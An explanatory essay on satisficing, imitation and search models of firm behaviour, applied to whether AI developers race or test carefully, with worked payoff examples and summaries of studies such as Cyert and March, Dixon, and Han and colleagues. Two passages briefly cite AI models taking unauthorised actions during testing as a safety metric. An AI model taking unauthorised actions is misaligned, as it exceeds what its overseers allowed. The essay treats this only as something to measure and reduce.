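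Even with a complete list, the calculation can be hard. In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, Liu (2026) studied a decision-maker who knows every possible state of the world, its initial probability, and the process that generates the evidence. Assuming a standard conjecture in computer science, Liu proved that no fast procedure can find the best action for every kind of evidence unless one action is best in every state. That exception covers a committed racer but not a conditional developer. The result is about the hardest cases, so a particular developer's calculation may be manageable. Good approximations are also feasible on average when only a few different signals are possible, but a safety report of several hundred pages is one of a vast number that a rival might have written.

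Richard Cyert and James March built on Simon's ideas in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They argued that firms try to avoid uncertainty rather than estimate it. Firms react to recent results so that they don't have to predict distant ones, and they rely on contracts and industry conventions that make other firms' behavior easier to predict.

### How a target moves

Cyert and March also proposed a rule for how targets change. If $A_t$ is a firm's current target, $E_t$ its own latest result and $C_t$ the latest result of comparable firms, its next target is

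$$A_{t+1} = a_1A_t + a_2E_t + a_3C_t, \qquad a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 1.$$

Suppose a developer wants its models to refuse at least 95% of dangerous requests in a standard test. Its latest model refuses 97%, and its competitors' models average 90%. If the developer gives its old target a weight of 0.6 and the other two figures 0.2 each, its next target falls to 94.4%, even though its model beat the old one.

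Competitors affect the target only through results the developer can see. A competitor's score of 90% has the same effect whether the competitor was reckless, ran out of time, or thinks refusals annoy customers. On the rational-choice account, the reason for the score matters a great deal because it helps the developer predict what the competitor will do next.

### Safety and growth as separate targets

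A firm that maximises needs a single scale on which to compare safety with growth. Simon did without one by giving the payoff several parts, $V_1, V_2$ and so on, each with its own target $k_i$. An outcome is satisfactory if

$$V_i \ge k_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

He had in mind a person comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige, or a group whose members want different things. A developer can likewise require that a model pass its safety tests and that revenue grow by half each year, without deciding how many dollars a percentage point of risk is worth.

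Cyert and March thought companies cope with conflicting goals by attending to them in turn. They described the firm as a coalition of departments and other groups that never fully agree. Production managers may get the steady schedule they want one month, and the sales department may get its rush order the next. As long as the two demands don't come at the same time, nobody has to decide which is more important. Spare money and staff time, which Cyert and March called *organisational slack*, make such conflicts less common.

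In an AI company, the safety team might win a longer testing period after an alarming result, and the product team might win an earlier launch after a bad quarter. An outsider who expected one consistent objective could take this for hypocrisy. It might also be dangerous, because the company could neglect safety whenever growth became pressing. The goals conflict openly when a model that the company needs to reach its revenue target fails its safety tests. The company must then look for an option that meets both targets or lower one of them, and Simon expected more persistent choosers to keep looking.

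### Satisficers in the running example

Suppose each developer in the running example repeats its last action if the payoff met the target, and otherwise switches. One starts with Fast and the other with Careful.

| Round | Actions, target 3 | Payoffs | Actions, target 1.5 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast, Careful | 3, 0 | Fast, Careful | 3, 0 |
| 2 | Fast, Fast | 2, 2 | Fast, Fast | 2, 2 |
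| 3 | Careful, Careful | 4, 4 | Fast, Fast | 2, 2 |
| 4 | Careful, Careful | 4, 4 | Fast, Fast | 2, 2 |

Suppose one developer starts out Careful and the other Fast, and each switches when its payoff is below a target. With a target of 3, the Careful developer gets 0 and switches to Fast. Both then get 2, which is still below the target, so both switch to Careful and stay there. With a target of 1.5, the Careful developer also switches to Fast, but both then stay Fast because 2 is above the target.

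Neither developer considers the other's intentions. The fear that spread from firm to firm under rational choice can't start here, because no firm acts on a guess about how frightened the others are. With a target of 3, play also follows the same path in the prisoner's dilemma, where a developer that goes Fast alone gets 5. Once both developers are getting 4, either could gain by going Fast, but neither tries it because 4 already meets its target.

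A higher target isn't always better. At a target of 3.5, both developers are dissatisfied in the first round, so both switch, and they keep swapping practices forever. If dissatisfied developers sometimes don't switch, the two eventually stop swapping and both end up Careful. At any target above 4, no outcome satisfies them, so they never settle.

Against a committed racer, a satisficer with a fixed target of 3 would alternate between payoffs of 0 and 2 indefinitely. If it instead starts Careful with a target of 3 and moves that target a tenth of the way towards its latest payoff after each round, it plays Careful four times and then stays Fast from the eighth round. It protects itself without working out what kind of rival it faces, although a firm that recognised the racer immediately would have avoided the four payoffs of 0.

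### When satisficers end up careful

Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994) analysed a class of games that includes the running example in *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games*. Their players become more inclined to repeat an action if its payoff beats the target and to try another if it falls short, and they occasionally start afresh at random. The target is fixed during play but has to match the average payoff it leads to.

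Bendor and colleagues proved that in a game with the running example's payoffs, either both developers being Careful or both being Fast can last. Developers that expect a payoff of 4 keep experimenting until they get it, while those that expect 2 settle for it. If the payoff for being Fast alone were less than 2, only the outcome where both are Careful would last.

A low target makes the careful outcome fragile. At a target of 2, a single accidental switch can move the pair from both Careful to both Fast. The developer that is still Careful gets 0, so it switches to Fast too, and both accept the 2 they then get. They return to both Careful only if both switch by accident at the same time, because a developer that switches alone gets 0 and goes back to Fast.

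In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, Ray, Karandikar and colleagues (1998) let targets change during play. Napel (2002), in *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame*, applied the same model to bargaining and wrote the rule as

$$A_{t+1} = \lambda A_t + (1-\lambda)E_t,$$

which is Cyert and March's rule without the peers. Random shocks occasionally disturb the target. A dissatisfied player may switch, and is more likely to do so the further its payoff falls short, but is never certain to. Ray and colleagues proved that both players cooperate most of the time in the long run, in the prisoner's dilemma as well as in coordination games, provided that targets adjust slowly enough and shocks are rare enough.

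The speed at which targets adjust matters because a firm with poor results can either change what it does or lower its target. Suppose two developers are both Fast, with targets of 3 and payoffs of 2, and each one's chance of switching is half its shortfall. If their targets close half the remaining gap each round, there is an 8% chance that neither ever switches. If they close only a tenth of it, the chance is less than one in 100,000. Adjustment doesn't have to be extremely slow, at least in bargaining. When Napel simulated players who moved their targets a fifth of the way to their latest payoff each round, they failed to agree only about 1.5% of the time.

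Some related models are less encouraging. In *Learning aspiration in repeated games* (2005), the target is the average of all past payoffs, and players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate in the long run only if the gain from defecting is modest. Kim (1999), in *Satisficing and optimality in 2×2 common interest games*, found that players in coordination games take longer to settle on the best outcome the more strongly risk dominance favours a different one, as it does in the running example. Roy (2023), in *When Aspiring and Rational Agents Strive to Coordinate*, paired a satisficer with a short-sighted optimiser that occasionally makes mistakes, and found that they reach the better outcome most of the time if the satisficer's target adjusts quickly, whereas Ray and colleagues' condition was that targets adjust slowly. These are also long-run results, and AI developers may make only a few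 dozen major release decisions before the technology and its risks change completely.

### Targets set by other firms' profits

*Keeping up with the Joneses* (Dixon, 2000) ties each firm's target to the profits of firms elsewhere. Its model economy has many separate markets, each with two firms. A firm that earns less than the target experiments, and one that reaches it carries on as before. In the simplest version, the target is the average profit across the economy, because shareholders and takeovers punish firms that earn less.

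Dixon proved that, under several conditions, almost every market reaches the outcome with the highest joint profit in the long run, even in a prisoner's dilemma. The two firms must be able to reach that outcome while earning equal profits. Their profit targets must not stay below average profit or rise above what the best equal split can provide. An experimenting firm must have some minimum chance of trying each action, and at least a few markets must have reached the best outcome at some point.

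Suppose the economy consists of pairs of firms playing the running example. In 10% of the pairs both firms are Careful, and in the rest both are Fast. The average payoff is 2.2, so every firm in a Fast pair is dissatisfied and experiments. If each of these firms picks an action at random, both firms in a quarter of the Fast pairs become Careful in the next round and stay that way.

When firms choose how much to produce, the best outcome for them in Dixon's model is collusion at their customers' expense, whereas joint restraint by AI developers could benefit the public. But Dixon's theorem relies on there being many separate pairs of firms, whose success would make a racing pair dissatisfied with its own results. The frontier AI industry has only a few companies, competing in much the same market, so the theorem gives little reason to expect AI developers to become careful on their own.

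### Robust satisficing

Simon recommended satisficing to choosers with limited knowledge and computing power. *What Makes a Good Decision?* (2011), by Barry Schwartz, Yakov Ben-Haim and Cliff Dacso, argues that satisficing can be the right policy even for someone with unlimited computing power, if the probabilities are unknown. The paper draws on Ben-Haim's earlier work on decisions under severe uncertainty. In *robust satisficing*, the chooser sets a target, makes a best estimate of the unknown quantity, and picks the option that would still meet the target under the widest range of errors in that estimate.

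Let $R(a,p)$ be the payoff from action $a$ when the true probability of a Careful rival is $p$. With an estimate $\tilde p$ and a target $r$, the robustness of $a$ is the largest error $h$ for which

$$R(a,p) \ge r \quad \text{whenever } |p - \tilde p| \le h.$$

Simon had seen similar behavior when he gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability they couldn't compute. They were reluctant to choose that option and tried to invent alternatives that depended less on the event.

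Suppose a developer's best guess is that its rival is 90% likely to be Careful, but it doesn't trust the figure. In the running example, the expected payoff is $4p$ for Careful and $p+2$ for Fast, where $p$ is the probability that the rival is Careful. If the target is 2.8, Careful meets it as long as $p$ is at least 70%, and Fast as long as $p$ is at least 80%. Careful leaves more room for error in the estimate, so the developer should be Careful. If the target is 2.4, Careful needs a $p$ of at least 60% and Fast only 40%, so the developer should be Fast. The choice switches from Fast to Careful when the target rises above about 2.67. This threshold is the same for any estimate, provided that at least one action would meet the target if the estimate were right.

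Robust satisficing therefore does not always favour caution towards rivals. A developer best protects modest goals by going Fast. The case for caution is clearer when the uncertainty is about the technology. Longer testing may reduce expected revenue but keep the risk of a serious accident acceptable even if the model is several times more dangerous than its makers think.

The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich has criticised Ben-Haim's method for examining errors around a single estimate, which is of little use if that estimate is wildly wrong, as it may well be for a new technology.

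### Do targets drift downwards?

Critics of satisficing can argue that competition will lower safety targets over time. If rivals test less and still prosper, a developer lowers its own target and tests less, its rivals then lower theirs, and so on.

Cyert and March's rule does not by itself pull a careful developer down to its rival's level. Suppose one developer aims to test each model for eight weeks and its rival aims for four. Each meets its target, then sets the next one by giving the other's latest result a weight of one quarter and its own a weight of three quarters. Both end up at six weeks. The more careful developer falls to four only if its rival ignores it and stays at four, in which case its testing goes from eight weeks to 7, 6.25, 5.7 and so on. If the careful developer stayed at eight and the rival adjusted, the rival would rise towards eight in the same way, which is the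 effect Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on. Whether testing rises or falls depends on which developer refuses to adjust, and one committed to racing has good reason to refuse.

A developer can resist the pull by adjusting slowly and by choosing carefully whom to compare itself with. Dixon contrasts his model with Fernando Vega-Redondo's 1997 model, in which firms in a single market imitate the most successful one and drive one another to the most competitive outcome. In the running example, a developer that is Fast alone gets 3 while its Careful rival gets 0. If they compare themselves only with each other, being Careful seems like the mistake. Once both are Fast, they do equally well and see no reason to change. A developer that compared its safety work with that of airlines or nuclear plants would not be pulled down this way.

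A harder problem is that a firm can do well while running a serious risk. Suppose that when both developers are Fast, each receives 3 in nine rounds out of ten and −7 in the tenth, when there is an accident. The average is still 2. Two satisficers with a target of 3 now stay Fast until the accident happens, while a firm that calculated expected payoffs would account for the risk from the start. If nobody could recover from the accident, the satisficers would learn of the risk too late. A separate safety target solves this only if the developer measures something that gives a warning before an accident, such as how often its models take unauthorised actions during testing.

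## Search and imitation: how firms find safety practices

A developer can use a safety target to see that its current practice has failed, but not to work out what to do instead. In models of rational choice, each firm starts with a list of possible actions, so this difficulty doesn't arise. Real firms mostly search for their options or copy them from other firms.

### Looking near the problem

In Cyert and March's account of problem-driven search, a firm that misses its target looks for a fix close to its current practice and stops at the first adequate one. Suppose a new model takes unauthorised actions in 3% of test runs and the developer's target is 1%. Its engineers retrain the model on examples of the failure. If that brings the rate down to 0.9%, they stop without checking whether another method would have reached 0.1%. They consider bigger changes, such as restricting what the model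 can access or postponing its release, only if retraining fails.

Cyert and March noticed that search can also start from a solution, when people with a pet project look for a problem it might solve. A security team that has wanted better equipment for years, for example, may get it after an incident that the equipment would not have prevented.

Banerjee, Lampel and Bhalla (2019), in *Two Cheers For Diversity*, doubted that whole organisations search in such an orderly way. They gave teams a repetitive number puzzle with two simple rules for solving it, and did not mention a hidden shortcut that made the work much faster. Among teams that saw only their own results, 28% found the shortcut. The experimenters told other teams that they were doing worse than their peers, whether or not this was true, and 87% of those teams found it. So some teams search widely without any shortfall, and many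 more do when they think they are behind. An AI developer that believes it lags its rivals may also search more widely, but if it thinks it lags in sales, it will look for speed rather than safety.

### When safety measures depend on one another

Making small changes to current practices works well if each safety measure helps by the same amount whatever else the firm does. *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997), by the management scholar Daniel Levinthal, examines what happens when the effects of choices depend on one another. It uses a model from biology in which an organisation makes $N$ yes-or-no choices, giving $2^N$ possible combinations. The effect of each choice on performance depends on $K$ of the others. If height represents performance, $K=0$ gives a smooth hill with one peak. As $K$ rises, the landscape becomes rugged, with many peaks of different heights.

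In an invented example with $N=3$, a developer can add a filter that blocks dangerous answers, give outside testers deep access to its models, and build a secure site for testers to work in. The scores combine safety and cost.

| Measures in place | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Filter | 6 |
| Testers | 3 |
| Secure site | 3 |
| Filter and testers | 5 |
| Filter and secure site | 5 |
| Testers and secure site | 8 |
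| All three | 9 |

Testers might leak the model unless they work at a secure site, and the site is a waste of money without them. A developer that starts with nothing and makes whichever single change helps most will add the filter and score 6. Any further single change would lower its score, so it stops there, although all three measures together would score 9. A developer that started with testers alone and followed the same rule would add the secure site, then the filter, and reach 9. Levinthal found that an organisation's form at its founding has lasting effects because it determines which peak the organisation finds. If the measures didn't interact, and the filter always added 2 points and the others 1.5 each, both developers would reach 9.

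Raising the target does not help the stuck developer. With a target of 8, it is dissatisfied with its 6 but still can't see any single step that would improve it. Zeijen, Romagnoli and Marengo (2025), in *Signposts for Problemistic Search*, simulated firms that also have a floor, the lowest performance they will accept. A firm short of its target will temporarily accept a worse result if it stays at or above the floor. In the example, a developer with a target of 8 and a floor of 5 adds testers, drops to 5, then adds the secure site and reaches 9. With a floor of 5.5, it would not accept the drop to 5, so it stays at 6.

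Zeijen and colleagues defined targets and floors by rank among competitors. When all firms had the same target and floor, long-run performance depended on the floor, and whole populations with very low floors could eventually find the best combination. When badly performing firms risked going out of business, moderate floors did better. The paper's real-life example is BlackBerry's maker, which responded to the iPhone with a clickable screen and an app store but would not give up its keyboard, and never recovered.

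A low floor is hard to recommend to an AI developer because the halfway point in the example is a period when outsiders have access to a powerful model but no secure place to use it, so someone could steal the model. Making both changes at once would be better, but somebody has to see the connection beforehand. *Toward Formal Representations of Search* points out that when parts depend strongly on one another, improving each part separately cannot optimise the whole. A developer whose testing and security teams each do their job well can therefore stay stuck at 6.

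The simulated firms in these models can see exactly how good a neighbouring option is before adopting it, but nobody can measure the safety of a frontier AI model that precisely. People also behave less mechanically than the simulated firms. In *Search on Rugged Landscapes*, a laboratory experiment with the same kind of task, participants stayed near their current choice after success and searched further away after failure, much as Cyert and March would expect. But they explored too much, often giving up on local improvements they should have pursued.

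### Copying whoever did best

A stuck developer could also escape by copying a rival that has all three measures, even without knowing why they work together, but it would have to see all three. Companies like to announce when they bring in outside testers, but they say much less about their security. If a developer with a filter copied only the testers, it would go from 6 to 5.

*From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013) describes imitation as attractive to players who know little about their environment but can see others' actions and results. A developer that can see its rivals' releases and sales, but not its rivals' reasons, is in roughly this position.

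Suppose both developers in the running example copy whoever earned more in the last round. If one is Fast and the other Careful, the Fast one earns 3 and the Careful one earns 0, so both end up Fast and stay there, although each would earn 4 if both were Careful. If each developer also departs from the rule by accident once in a hundred rounds, a pair that starts Careful will not stay Careful for long. One accident is enough to move both to Fast, but moving them back takes two in the same round. Over the long run, both are Careful in only one round out of 200.

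A developer that switched to Fast alone would see that its payoff had fallen if it compared it with its previous one, but a developer that imitates others looks only at which firm has the highest payoff. Imitation therefore makes firms act as if they wanted to beat their rivals, even if none of them cares about that.

Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, proved a similar result for markets in which firms choose how much to produce. For example, suppose three firms have no costs and face a price of 120 minus their total output. If each produces 20, they maximise their joint profit and earn 1,200 apiece. In equilibrium, each produces 30 and earns 900. If one firm then tries 31, the price falls from 30 to 29, so that firm earns 899 and the others earn 870. The others copy it because it earned the most, even though it earned less than before. This continues until each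 firm produces 40, the price has fallen to cost, and no firm makes a profit. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the result to other games, including contests in which players spend resources to win a prize.

Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, showed that Vega-Redondo's proof fails if one firm has even slightly lower fixed costs. That firm can raise or lower its output and still earn the most, so the others copy choices that had nothing to do with its success. Similarly, if the AI developer with the most computing power cut its testing, its rivals could attribute its success to the cut and copy it.

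They then tested this market on 45 students in groups of three. The students did not know how their payoffs depended on their choices, but they saw what the other two had produced and earned. Over 60 rounds, they produced an average of about 34 units each per round, and the most common choice was 40. Profits were about 40% below the equilibrium level. Giving one student in each group a hidden cost advantage made no significant difference. According to Apesteguia and colleagues, people in earlier experiments also competed harder once they could see their rivals' choices and profits, even if they already knew enough to work out the equilibrium.

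Friedman and colleagues ran a similar market for 1,200 four-second rounds. It was as competitive as in the earlier experiments for about 50 rounds, but then output began to fall, and pairs of players ended up close to full collusion. They had largely stopped copying the best earner and were matching what the other player did, so they punished a rival who expanded and forgave one who cut back. They also reversed any change of their own that had lowered their profit. The players seem never to have learned their best responses.

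This is encouraging about people but less so about AI developers, who make only a few dozen major release decisions and so would still be in the competitive phase. They also can't match or reward a rival that goes back to longer testing without their knowing.

### Copying what everyone accepts

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that organisations in the same field grow alike, whether or not this makes them more efficient. Some of the pressure to conform comes from governments and powerful customers, and some from professionals who share the same training and carry its standards from one employer to another. The rest comes from uncertainty. When an organisation's goals are ambiguous or it doesn't understand its technology well, it copies others that it considers legitimate or successful.

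In Vega-Redondo's model, firms would drop a costly safety practice as soon as a rival without it earned more. In DiMaggio and Powell's account, they would keep the practice, even a useless one, as long as respected companies had it, because dropping it would make them look irresponsible to regulators, customers and recruits. If several well-known developers publish safety frameworks, a newcomer will probably publish one too, but the frameworks' similarity doesn't show that any of them works.

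The matching rule that Friedman and colleagues discuss is a rough formal version of this. Suppose three developers test their models for eight, eight and five weeks, and each then adopts the group's average regardless of what anyone earned. All three move to seven weeks and stay there. They would also have stayed at two weeks if they had all started there. With three or more firms, any shared practice can last under this rule, so the practice the industry settles on depends on where it began and on chance events along the way.

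Both kinds of copying probably happen at once, and which prevails may depend on the practice. Everyone can see a release date and its effect on sales, so developers are likely to copy the release timing of successful companies. The benefit of publishing a risk report is much harder to see, so a developer deciding whether to write one has little to go on except what other companies do.

### A race in which strategies spread by imitation

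*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models an AI race in which developers copy what succeeds. Two developers compete to dominate an area of AI, which takes a safe developer $W$ rounds. In each round they share a market worth $b$ in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first wins a prize $B$, far larger than $b$, and they split it if they finish together.

In each round, every developer is either Safe or Unsafe, which correspond to Careful and Fast. Safe development costs $c$ per round. Unsafe development avoids this cost and is $s$ times as fast, but with probability $p_{fo}$ others find out that the developer is Unsafe, and it earns nothing from the market in that round. A developer that is always Unsafe also has a probability $p_r$ of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and one that is Unsafe half the time should face half that risk.

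Some developers are always Safe and some always Unsafe. Others are *conditionally safe*, which means they start Safe and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round. Strategies spread through a population of 100. From time to time, a developer that earned $f_A$ compares itself with one that earned $f_B$ and adopts the other's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(f_B - f_A)}},$$

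where $\beta$ measures how strongly success attracts imitators. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Han and colleagues mostly use, a developer copies one that earned 10 more about 73% of the time. Very occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random.

When the end of the race is near, the prize outweighs everything else. With $W=100$, $B=10{,}000$, $b=4$, $c=1$, $s=1.5$ and $p_{fo}=0.5$, the formulas give these average payoffs per round.

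| Disaster risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe | Imitation favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 121 | 61 | 2 | Unsafe |
| 60% | 51 | 60 | 31 | 2 | Unsafe |
| 70% | 51 | 45 | 23 | 2 | Unsafe |
| 80% | 51 | 30 | 15 | 2 | Safe |

At a risk of 20%, both developers do better by being Unsafe because they reach the prize sooner. At 60%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 70%, the payoffs form an assurance game much like the running example, but imitation still leads to Unsafe development because Unsafe is the risk-dominant choice.

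Where these changes occur depends mainly on speed. If the prize is all that matters, two Safe developers each get $B/2W$ per round, and two Unsafe ones get $(1-p_r)sB/2W$. Safe is better for the pair if

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

Imitation favours Safe only if it also does better on average against an even mix of Safe and Unsafe rivals, which requires

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

With $s = 1.5$, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers would be better off if all were Safe, but they become Unsafe by copying one another. With five developers in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94%, since a single Unsafe competitor is enough to take the prize. Conditional safety doesn't help here, because by the time a conditionally safe developer responds, its rival is one round ahead, which in this model wins the whole prize.

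When the finishing line is distant, the result changes because ordinary sales matter more than the prize. With $W$ at one million, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round. A developer caught being unsafe now loses most of what it could earn, a loss that was trivial when the prize was worth 100 per round. At a disaster risk of 20%, a Safe developer earns slightly more than an Unsafe one against a Safe rival (1.0 versus 0.97) and much more against an Unsafe rival (1.8 versus 1.2), so safe development spreads.

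Two Unsafe developers would each earn 1.2 in that distant race, compared with 1.0 each if both were Safe. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases. But they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out anyone else a disaster would hurt, so their conclusion follows only if developers are the only people who matter. When they let a disaster hit the Safe rival too, the thresholds for the near race stayed the same, but only because a Safe developer that is losing the race has almost no payoff left to lose in the model.

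The formulas also seem to omit the risk of disaster from the payoff of a conditionally safe developer facing an Unsafe one, even though that developer is itself Unsafe in every round but the first. Without monitoring, the formulas imply that conditional safety spreads in a distant race when the disaster risk is above 25%. Including the missing risk raises that threshold to 50%.

Han and colleagues turned to theory in 2019 and 2020 because data on the AI race were hard to get. They acknowledged that unsafe conduct never lengthens the race in their model, and that general AI might require winning several races instead of one. A bigger problem is that the model's 100 developers can compare the results of many separate races, which a handful of frontier companies in a single race cannot do. Applying Dixon's theorem to these companies raises the same problem. The result about races with a near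 finishing line is less affected than the model's other results, since it depends mostly on the payoffs, which a developer could also calculate.

Later papers built on the basic game. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) added punishments for unsafe developers and rewards for safe ones. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) placed developers in networks instead of assuming that each was equally likely to race any other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) fitted an evolutionary model with a fourth strategy to human players' choices.

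### When a simple rule beats a calculation

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple rules can be more accurate than optimisation when data are few, even with unlimited computation. He therefore disagrees with the ranking presented so far, in which imitation and local search seem to be poor substitutes for working out the best answer.

His favourite example is investment. An optimiser estimates each asset's returns and risks from past prices and calculates the best portfolio, while a simple rule divides the money equally. In 2009, Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared 14 optimising methods with the equal split and found that none did consistently better on new data. They estimated that with 25 assets, optimisation would need about 250 years of monthly prices to beat the equal split reliably. A method that estimates many quantities from a short record also fits random fluctuations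 in that record, which causes an error called *variance*. A simple rule has little variance but more *bias*, which is error from its built-in assumption.

The same trade-off applies to guessing what a rival will do. Suppose one developer always assumes a 50% chance that its rival will be Careful, and another uses the share of past decisions in which the rival was Careful. If the true chance is 60%, the fixed guess has a squared error of 0.01. The estimate from past decisions has an expected squared error of $0.24/n$ after $n$ decisions, so it is more accurate on average only after more than 24 decisions. No AI developer has that many comparable decisions by a rival. But if the true chance is 90%, the fixed guess has a squared error of 0.16, and the estimate from past decisions is more accurate on average after one decision.

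A one-off race therefore meets Gigerenzer's condition about data, but a simple rule also works only where its bias is small. People usually find out where that is by using the rule many times and checking the results. An investor can test the equal split on decades of markets, but a developer has no earlier races to build superintelligent AI on which to test "do what the leader does". The harm done by errors also matters, since a rule that is right on average may still be a bad one if a single mistake is irreversible. In the running example, a developer that assumes its rival is 50% likely to be Careful is below the two-thirds threshold, so it will always be Fast. If the rival is in fact 90% likely to be Careful, this lowers the developer's expected score by 0.7 of a point each time.

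Rivals also react to a developer's rule, whereas share prices hardly react to one small investor's. This can favour simple rules. A competitor can understand a rule such as "We don't release a model that fails this test" and, if the results are public, check whether the developer follows it. A developer that weighed up the probabilities afresh before every release would be much harder to predict, and in an assurance game a rival that can't predict the developer has good reason to be Fast.

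## Where the two accounts predict different behaviour

Many economists would say that the two accounts don't really conflict. Thinking, testing and gathering information all take time and money. A firm that stops early or follows a simple rule may therefore be acting just as it would after a full calculation that included that time and money.

### The case that there is no dispute

Stigler's *The Economics of Information* (1961) made this argument for ordinary shopping. Suppose half of all sellers ask $2 for a product and half ask $3. A buyer who checks one seller pays $2.50 on average. Checking two lowers the expected price to $2.25, three to about $2.13 and four to about $2.06. Each extra check saves half as much as the one before, so the buyer should stop when the next would cost more than it saves. If each check costs 10 cents, someone buying one unit should check three sellers. Someone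 buying ten should check six, because each check saves ten times as much. Neither buyer sees every seller's price, but planning a longer search would cost them more than they could expect to save.

Testing an AI model can work the same way. Suppose a new model has a 16% chance of a serious flaw, and each week of testing halves the chance that one remains. The developer loses 120 if it releases a flawed model and 1 for each week of delay. The fourth week lowers the chance from 2% to 1%, which reduces the expected loss by 1.2, but a fifth would reduce it by only 0.6, so the developer stops after four weeks. A satisficer that accepts any chance of 1% or less also stops then.

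In Milton Friedman's 1953 version of the argument, firms act as if they maximised their returns, without having to calculate anything. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) quotes a passage in which he granted that a theory's assumptions are never realistic and asked only whether its predictions are accurate enough. Someone could predict an expert billiards player's shots by solving equations, even though the player doesn't solve them. Players improve through practice, and competition is supposed to have a similar effect on firms, because those whose habits lose money eventually close. On this view, a developer that copies its rivals or uses a rule of thumb will still end up close to the best response.

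The most developed version is *rational inattention*, which Christopher Sims introduced in 2003. The decision-maker can learn anything, but attention has a price. It chooses what to learn, and then what to do, so as to maximise

$$E[U] - \lambda I,$$

where $U$ is the payoff, $I$ measures how much uncertainty the information removes on average, and $\lambda$ is the price per unit. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, show that such a decision-maker makes random mistakes, responds more to the facts when the stakes are higher or information is cheaper, and often considers only a few of the available actions.

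In the running example, suppose that going from a fifty-fifty guess about the rival to certainty would reduce the developer's payoff by 2.8 points. The developer then investigates its rival only if it starts out between about 58% and 75% sure that the rival will be Careful. Otherwise it chooses without investigating, going Fast if it is less sure than that and being Careful if it is more sure. If all the payoffs were four times as large and the reduction for information stayed the same, the range would widen to between 33% and 91%. So a developer that ignores its rivals' intentions may have good reason to. Maćkowiak and colleagues say the theory also explains why people prepare too little for rare events, which might otherwise count as evidence against rational choice.

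These arguments overlap. The 2019 paper *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* notes that some models of gathering evidence bit by bit predict exactly the same choices as rational inattention if attention has a particular kind of cost.

### Why the dispute survives

Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, identified a problem with counting the cost of thinking. Let $\Pi(X)$ be the payoff from a decision $X$, such as how long to test. If the firm deliberates for a time $T$, at a cost of $C$ per hour, it reaches the decision $X(T)$. It now has two problems:

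$$P:\ \text{choose } X \text{ to maximise } \Pi(X)$$

$$F(P):\ \text{choose } T \text{ to maximise } E[\Pi(X(T))] - CT$$

Solving $F(P)$ also takes thought, so the firm has to decide how much thought to give it, and so on without end. Conlisk asks why a firm that can't solve $P$ should be able to solve $F(P)$, which is often harder. To know when to stop thinking, the firm has to know how much another hour would improve its decision. Conlisk accepts that economists may reasonably stop at $F(P)$ when they build models. But a real firm has to end the sequence with something other than optimisation, such as habit or intuition.

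Stigler conceded that a buyer in a wholly new market has no idea how widely prices vary, and so no idea how much search is rational. The developer in the testing example knew that the chance of a flaw was 16%, that each week of testing would halve it, and what a flaw would cost. A developer of a new kind of AI may know none of these. Artinger and colleagues distinguish *risk*, where the decision-maker knows every possible outcome and its probability, from *uncertainty*, where nobody can list the outcomes in advance. They argue that optimisation sets the standard under risk but that satisficing can do better under uncertainty. Leonard Savage, a founder of expected-utility theory, thought the theory didn't apply even to planning a picnic, because something unforeseen could happen.

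A follower of Friedman can reply that none of this matters if firms don't calculate, but would still have to explain what brings their behaviour close to the optimum. Billiards players get there by practice, which Conlisk points out works best with frequent repetition, good feedback and stable conditions. AI developers' few major releases offer little of that. Conlisk compares a young person planning a whole life to a beginner at billiards, taking a first shot in poor light on a warped, moving table while friends and relatives guide the cue. He puts firms' long-run technology choices in the same class.

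There may also be no practical procedure for a firm to learn. Liu's results cover every efficient procedure, whether a firm calculates it or picks it up by habit. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't necessarily help. In the running example, a developer that always goes Fast gets at least three quarters of the best expected payoff available, whatever it learns about its rival. If a standard conjecture is true, no efficient procedure without randomness can guarantee a larger fraction for every kind of evidence. This result describes the worst case, as does Liu's result on exact choice.

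Market selection is especially unreliable at preventing catastrophes. Suppose a developer that skips a precaution grows by 21% a year instead of 20%, but runs a 2% risk each year of a disaster that destroys it. Its expected growth is only 18.6%, so skipping the precaution is a mistake. But there is an 82% chance that no disaster happens in ten years, in which case the careless developer ends up 9% larger than the careful one. Investors and imitators would wrongly conclude that skipping the precaution was the better choice. If the disaster would destroy the careful developer too, the market can't reward care even afterwards. Selection could still help if the habits that prevent catastrophes also prevent small, frequent accidents that drive customers away, but a developer can't assume that they do.

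These replies show that economists can't assume firms will behave as if they optimised, especially when the danger is rare and new, though the replies don't prove that firms satisfice.

### Making the accounts testable

Anyone who can choose the search costs after seeing the decision can make any stopping point look optimal, and Conlisk complains that economists often do this. Satisficing has the same weakness, because an observer who infers the target from the decision will always find that the firm met it. To test either account, a researcher has to set the costs or the target beforehand and then see what happens when conditions change.

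The four-week testing example shows which changes are useful.

| Conditions | Weeks of testing by a cost-minimiser | Weeks of testing by a satisficer with a 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 4 | 4 |
| A flaw would do eight times the harm | 7 | 4 |
| Each week of delay costs twice as much | 3 | 4 |
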